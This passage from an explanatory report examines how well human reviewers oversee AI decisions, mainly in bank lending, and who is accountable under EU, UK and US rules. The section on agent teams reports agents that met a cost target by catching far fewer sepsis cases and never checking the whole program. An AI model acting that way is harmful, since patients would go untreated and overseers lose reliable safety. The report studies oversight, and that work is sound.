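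Automation bias is real, but no single figure describes its size. Loan officers are professionals doing their own job, which should help them catch AI errors. However, a default may come years after the decision, so they get much less feedback than a pathologist whose colleagues can re-examine the same slide.

### Bankers with a biased model

The experiment most similar to lending work comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times.

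The applicants were real people from an earlier group of 528, who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan, tripled it, and decided how much to give back. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. A banker's pay depended on how much a chosen applicant had returned, and a recruiter's on how many sums a chosen applicant had got right.

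About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told each group what kind of model it had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both models to the same extent. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they favoured men instead of women. So the professionals did not stop a biased model from changing who got chosen, even though they knew what it was.

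The AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The bankers received a more specific warning, about the model they were using, but it made no measurable difference to how much they relied on it. A single choice between a man and a woman also gives a reviewer little evidence, which is another reason to have someone look for patterns across many decisions.

The professionals also often went against the models' advice. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take an algorithm's advice algorithm aversion, and conclude that it was a bigger factor than automation bias. People tended to follow the advice when it suited their own preferences.

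In interviews, 13 of the participants said they put their company's interests above their own sense of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A bank, for example, could send its loan officers a quarterly list of the loans they approved against the model's advice, showing which ones had defaulted.

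### The Swedish mammography trial

Human review can also work well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas.

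| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The last difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure. Earlier results showed that it reduced the number of readings by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

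Dratsch and colleagues had also studied radiologists reading mammograms with AI, so the task alone cannot explain the success. Several features of the Swedish workflow probably helped:

- The AI pointed to something the radiologist could check. A mark on an image invites her to look at that spot and judge for herself. A loan officer who sees "23% risk of default" has nothing comparable to look at.
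- It directed attention to where it was most useful. The second radiologist's time went to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, instead of being spread evenly over thousands of healthy women.
- People and AI did different jobs. The AI sorted the images and the radiologists interpreted them. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided the work, though it can't show that the division was the cause.
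- The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the AI's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the later suggestions were deliberately wrong.

The trial compared two complete workflows, so it cannot show how much each feature contributed. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone. It shows that AI can make radiologists better at screening, but not how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. It tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country.

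A bank could use the same design. Its model could send straightforward applications to one officer and doubtful ones to two, and highlight entries that need checking, such as an income that doesn't match the payslip. The officers would then spend their time on questions they can answer from the file.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent may ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. In its standard manual mode, it asks permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone is only weak evidence that users miss errors.

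Anthropic commissioned a test with planted errors, much like the one that Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA) recommends. Partway through a coding session, a research vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a specially built environment, so they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, which gave it a reason to stress the weakness of manual review. But even if real users were three times as vigilant, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

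Users respond differently to Claude Code's plans for whole tasks than to its permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans. They may have rejected many of them because they wanted something else, not because they found an error. Still, plans come up less often than permission requests and are easier to relate to what the user is trying to do. Asking for approval of plans therefore fits Singapore's advice to require approval only at selected points.

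Anthropic reports that users switch off permission checks from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

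Anthropic's summary, which CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* reproduces, describes users who move from reviewing each action ("in the loop") to stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). These users interrupt the agent more often. That would happen even if they supervised no better, because once they switch approvals off, they can only stop the agent by interrupting it. They may be supervising well, but the figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

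### Do reviewers stop looking?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied changes over months, rather than a single session, in how 400 people reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42% in the latest tenth, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%.

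Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general. The submissions also did not get smaller. Reviewers who became more approving tended to comment less, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of habituation, where people look less closely after many good submissions. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because of a growing backlog.

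Another explanation is that the agents got better. All of the main ones received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. If the code improved, careful reviewers would approve more of it and leave fewer comments.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) gives some support to the more favourable reading. It examined about 26,900 comments from the same collection of reviews and found no significant decline in how technically specific or actionable they were, although a more sensitive analysis detected changes in individual reviewers' style. Reviewers may therefore have written fewer comments of similar quality, but the comments don't show how many faults the reviewers missed.

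### Reviewers in teams of agents

Some organisations have agents check each other's work, which avoids the problem of tired human reviewers but has its own problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, because treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis already brings the average to $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

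A team of agents, made up of one manager and eight programmers, usually sacrificed more safety than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the programs caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With two older models, the difference was five points or less. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at three points. An organisation therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from tests of the team on a different task.

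Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers did not reliably help, and neither did telling reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the whole system. They tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager.

On the sepsis task, teams were less safe than single agents mainly because of diffusion of responsibility, with each agent keeping to its own part of the program. Teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they found it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in safety. The link was much weaker on the news task.

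The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, was effective for a set of consulting proposals.

The study had no human reviewers and used only Anthropic's models. But a person who approves each agent's contribution separately could easily have the same blind spot. At a bank, one agent might correctly extract monthly income from payslips, and another might score applicants correctly when given annual income. An officer who checks each agent's work separately could approve both and miss that the combined system treats every applicant's income as a twelfth of what it is.

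### Field data on overrides

Experiments like these usually give the reviewer the same information as the AI so that the comparison is fair. Gaudeul and colleagues did so deliberately. This is a serious limitation for lending, because a loan officer's most useful contribution may be information the AI lacks, and these experiments cannot measure it. The bankers in the interviews similarly said that their value lay in assessing an applicant's particular situation.

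Experiments with planted errors may not show how well reviewers catch errors in practice. Researchers can only plant mistakes they have thought of, and those may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. They also tend to plant many, because an experiment with one error in every hundred cases would take too long. People who see an error every few minutes may stay more alert than a reviewer who sees one a week. Most experiments are also too short to show whether reviewers lose skill over several years.

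Field studies avoid these problems, but they often lack a record of which decisions were correct. To estimate d and f directly, a bank would need to know the correct decision for every file. Srivastava and Sah therefore ask for the total number of decisions as well as the number of harms, and for logs of near misses, which are failures that someone caught in time.

Finding out whether review helps at all is easier, because review changes the outcome only when the officer and the model disagree. In the first example above, with 10,000 files, the officers would overturn 200 wrong recommendations and 190 right ones. The bank needs to know only who was right in those 390 cases.

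A bank may already have half of the answer in its records, because when an officer approves a loan that the model would have refused, the bank later sees whether the borrower repays. If the bank breaks even at a 20% default rate, these approvals are worthwhile on average if fewer than 20% of the borrowers default. If 30 out of 200 default, the rate is 15%, but with so few loans the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 21%. A bank with few overrides would need several years of records, or could pool its records with other banks.

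When an officer refuses someone the model would have approved, the override is harder to judge. The bank would need to lend to some of these applicants as a trial, as it would to check the model's own refusals. If more than 20% of those borrowers defaulted, the officers' refusals would be justified on average.

Neither calculation would reveal errors that the officers and the model both miss. To find those, the bank would need to lend to a random sample of applicants whom both wanted to refuse, and follow the loans that both approved. It should also record the officer's reason for each override, how long she spent on the file and how many she had already read that day. NIST has suggested collecting data on overrides and the reasons for them, but none of the studies described here follows loan officers' overrides through to repayment. A bank could begin with the loans its officers approved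 against the model's advice a few years ago, since most of those borrowers will by now have repaid or defaulted.

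## Who answers for a decision that a human reviewed?

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, an officer reads the file and agrees, and the applicant would in fact have repaid. The officer's review didn't help the applicant, and it may have reduced the applicant's rights, because some laws give people fewer rights when a person took part in the decision. When the mistake comes to light, the officer will be on record as having approved the refusal.

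### The AI Act looks at the purpose of the system

The EU's AI Act gives human review very little effect on a system's legal status. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose of a system decides whether it is high-risk, and human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A model that scores loan applicants is therefore high-risk whether officers read every file or none. This makes sense, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk class. If oversight could remove a system from the class, it would also remove the duty to provide oversight. (The OCC's risk tiers have this problem, since the degree of oversight helps to set the tier.)

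The Act does let a provider exempt a listed system that only does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares material for an assessment that comes later.

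The loan model does not qualify for the exemption because it makes a specific recommendation about each applicant, which the Commission considers more than preparation. It also profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them, and no system that does this can be exempt. The Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, sums up the Commission's position as "NO human-in-the-loop exemption".

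Human involvement can still affect whether a simpler tool is exempt. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. By the same reasoning, a provider might exempt a tool that summarises loan applications if officers must also read the originals. But an officer with a long queue may read only the summary, and then the exemption depends on a review that doesn't happen. The draft limits this risk by treating linked systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision. If the summary feeds into the loan model, the provider cannot exempt the summarising tool.

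The draft leaves a less obvious gap in what happens after a decision. Software that handles complaints about loan refusals is outside the high-risk class, as long as it does not reassess creditworthiness. A faulty version could send valid complaints to the wrong queue for months without breaching the Act's high-risk requirements.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

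### When a score is already a decision

Human involvement matters much more under EU data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People subject to such decisions are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

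In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), also known as *OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for a bank to avoid all this by having an officer sign each refusal. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

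The CJEU checked three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores this way.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

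The court concluded that a score is itself an automated decision when it plays a "determining role" in whether a lender grants credit. Otherwise, applicants could not find out how they had been judged, because SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score on the grounds that it had not made the decision, and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company must comply even if no applicant complains.

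MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that Article 22 can apply when a score is decisive but not the only factor. The CJEU left the German court to determine whether SCHUFA's scores had been decisive and whether an exception applied.

At the lending desk, the result may depend on who built the model. If the bank buys scores from an agency and almost always follows them, the case is very close to *SCHUFA*. If the bank runs its own model, the gap in legal protection that worried the court is smaller, because the bank both has the information and makes the decision. A court would then have to decide whether the officer had a real part in the decision.

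The bank can't answer that question from the officer's record of agreement. Suppose the model recommends 1,000 refusals and is wrong about 40 of them. A perfect officer would confirm 960, so she too would agree with the model in almost all cases. The better the model gets, the more a careful officer's record looks like that of someone who approves everything. The bank needs other evidence, such as her reasons for overturning refusals and the results of tests with planted errors.

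The EU's wider Digital Omnibus included a proposal to change Article 22 that could have weakened it. The campaign group EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states no longer contains the proposal.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK has written its test into law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets the phrase in draft guidance of March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" is automated decision-making), the person involved should:

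- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision before the organisation applies it, and the organisation should record how that person was involved. Designing the system does not count, because that happens long before anyone applies for a loan. Spot checks are not enough either. If an officer reads 200 of 4,000 refusals before the letters go out, the other 3,800 are still solely automated, and if she reads the 200 a month after the letters go out, all 4,000 refusals are solely automated.

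The ICO's criteria are much more concrete than the word "meaningful", which Green criticised in 2021 as undefined. But they set no minimum time per file, so a bank could train its officers and give them full authority, yet allow them only three minutes for each decision. An officer might struggle to consider the relevant data in that time, but the bank could argue that she had considered it.

Failing the test now has milder consequences. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's view that a 2025 Act replaced a prohibition that had exceptions with "a right of challenge with safeguards". A British bank therefore has less reason to pretend that an officer made a loan decision, because it may now refuse loans automatically if it has a lawful basis and provides the safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

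The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

### "A principal basis" in US federal guidance

The US Office of Management and Budget sets management rules for federal agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before use, monitor it, train its operators and give affected people a way to appeal.

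The memorandum applies to agencies, so it does not cover a private bank. But the Department of Agriculture lends directly to farmers, and it would have to apply this test to any loan model it used. A decision can have human oversight and still count as high-impact. The test refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one. If an official gives equal weight to the model's score and a visit to the farm, the score could be a principal basis, but it probably isn't if she uses it only to decide which applications to read first.

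The table applies the four tests to two lending desks with the same model.

| Test | What it turns on | Officers read each file and sometimes overrule the model | Officers approve every recommendation unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The system's intended purpose | High-risk | High-risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the decision is solely automated | Probably not covered, unless the score still plays a determining role | Probably covered |
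| UK data protection law | Meaningful human involvement in each decision | Not covered if the officers meet the ICO's criteria | Covered |
| US federal memorandum (for a government lender) | Whether the output is a principal basis for the decision | Probably high-impact | High-impact |

The AI Act's approach is the hardest to evade, since a bank gains nothing by hiring people to click "approve". Under the European and British data protection rules, a bank does benefit from involving people, so regulators have to keep checking whether the involvement is real, which is harder than reading a product description. But these rules also have a different purpose. The AI Act determines what safeguards a system needs before anyone uses it, while Article 22 determines what an applicant can demand about her own case, which is why it matters whether a person has already considered it.

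### How NIST changed its wording on blame

None of these tests shows who is to blame for a wrongful refusal. NIST's framework covers the question briefly, and NIST changed its answer between versions. In the March 2022 draft, it wrote that individual human operators and their organisations "should be answerable" for the outcomes of AI systems. In version 1.0, it wrote only that the role of AI actors "should be considered" when seeking accountability for outcomes. AI actors are the people and organisations that play an active part in a system's lifecycle, including those who develop, deploy and operate it.

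The draft was clearer, since a refused applicant could read it and know whom to ask. But it named the operator first, who at the bank would most naturally be the loan officer, and did not mention the company that built the model. The later wording lets the bank ask what each person and company could control, which is fairer to the officer. But it also lets an organisation consider everyone's role without holding anyone responsible.

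NIST partly makes up for this in Govern 2.3, which makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. At the bank, the executives would answer for using the model, for the number of wrongful refusals they were prepared to accept, and for how many officers they hired. This puts responsibility with the people who control the budget. But Govern 2.3 covers decisions about risk, not individual outcomes such as a refusal. An executive could defend every decision she made about the model and still owe an explanation to an applicant whose file the bank misread.

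### The moral crumple zone

When nobody settles these questions in advance, the nearest human can take the blame for an automated system over which she had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the company behind it.

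In March 2018, a test car that Uber was running in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid false alarms, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

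Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The operator had been looking at her phone, and the safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. But it also found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly and done too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert through hours in which almost nothing happened. It would be fair to hold both responsible, but only the operator faced a criminal charge.

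A loan officer faces less personal risk, since approving a wrongful refusal in good faith does not lead to prison. The same pattern can still appear on a smaller scale when an applicant complains. The bank can reply that an experienced officer reviewed the application, give the officer a warning and leave the model unchanged.

### What makes it fair to blame a reviewer

Blame is fair only if the reviewer had a reasonable chance of preventing the error. A loan officer needs the authority to change the result and enough information to recognise a bad recommendation. Sterz and colleagues also require both for effective oversight. She also needs enough time. If she has 200 files to review in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each, which may not be enough to open every attachment. The bank should also keep records of the model's recommendation, what her screen showed and the reason she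 gave for her decision.

The records protect both sides. Without them, the bank could claim that she ignored a warning the software never displayed, and she could claim to have read a letter she never opened.

A bank can also compare an officer who misses a forged payslip with her colleagues. Suppose its officers caught an average of eight out of 20 forged payslips in a test. An officer who later misses a similar forgery has done about as well as the bank had reason to expect. The bank knew that most such forgeries would get through and still relied on its officers' checks, so it should answer for the result. If the officers had caught 19 of the 20 under normal working conditions, it would be more reasonable to ask her what went wrong.

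### Dividing the duties

The AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider and the deployer. It has no comparable list for the individual officer, so her duties depend mostly on her job. The table suggests who should answer for some common failures.

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The provider knew that the model misjudged self-employed people and left this out of the instructions | The provider |
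| The bank used a model meant for salaried employees on self-employed people | The bank's owner of the model |
| The cut-off led to far more wrongful refusals than expected, and nobody changed it | The risk committee and the responsible executive |
| Officers had too little time to read the files | The executive who set the workload |
| An officer with enough time read a letter that explained a gap in employment and ignored it | The officer, and the manager who supervises her |

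A bank takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk model. The same can happen if it puts its own name on one, although a contract may allocate those duties differently. The Data Protection Report warns that a company can also become a provider by accident, by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. If a branch manager asks an ordinary chatbot which applicants are creditworthy, the bank may have to meet all the Act's requirements for providers, including technical documentation.

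Banks will have to put some of this in writing. The AI Act requires certain deployers, including those that score people's credit, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to send the results to the authorities from December 2027. A bank would be in an awkward position if its assessment described twenty-minute reviews but its officers had only three minutes for each one.

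### If everyone is responsible

A serious objection to dividing responsibility this way is that the applicant may find that nobody answers for the refusal. The officer could point to her workload, the executive to the committee, the committee to the provider's test results, and the provider to its instructions. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. On this view, it is better for one person to sign the decision and bear the consequences, even if that is sometimes harsh, because she then has a strong reason to be careful.

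As the objection says, a list of contributors is no use to the applicant. But the person who signs need not be the one who answers to her. The bank can answer to her for the whole decision, then work out internally, or with the provider, who was at fault. She should not have to find out whether the error began in the training data or with the officer. The ICO already takes this view of personal data. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously.

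Making the officer bear all the consequences would not produce the right kind of care, either. She cannot change the cut-off or retrain the model, so threatening her would not improve them. She might protect herself by agreeing with every recommendation, since a mistake is easier to defend if it followed the model's recommendation.

Responsibility inside an organisation can be divided without disappearing, as long as each part has an owner. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for this from the providers of the most powerful models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that these providers must define and allocate. The code does not apply to a bank's loan model, but a bank could borrow the scheme:

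- Risk oversight: a board committee questions the executives about wrongful refusals.
- Risk ownership: the head of lending answers for the model and the way officers use it.
- Risk support and monitoring: a risk team tracks errors and overrides, and warns the head of lending.
- Risk assurance: auditors check independently whether the other three arrangements work.

The code also requires providers to give these people suitable resources, including staff, money and access to information. Without that requirement, a company could just make a more senior employee the crumple zone. A head of lending who answers for the model but cannot see the provider's test results, hire more officers or suspend the system is in much the same position as the officer with 2.4 minutes per file.
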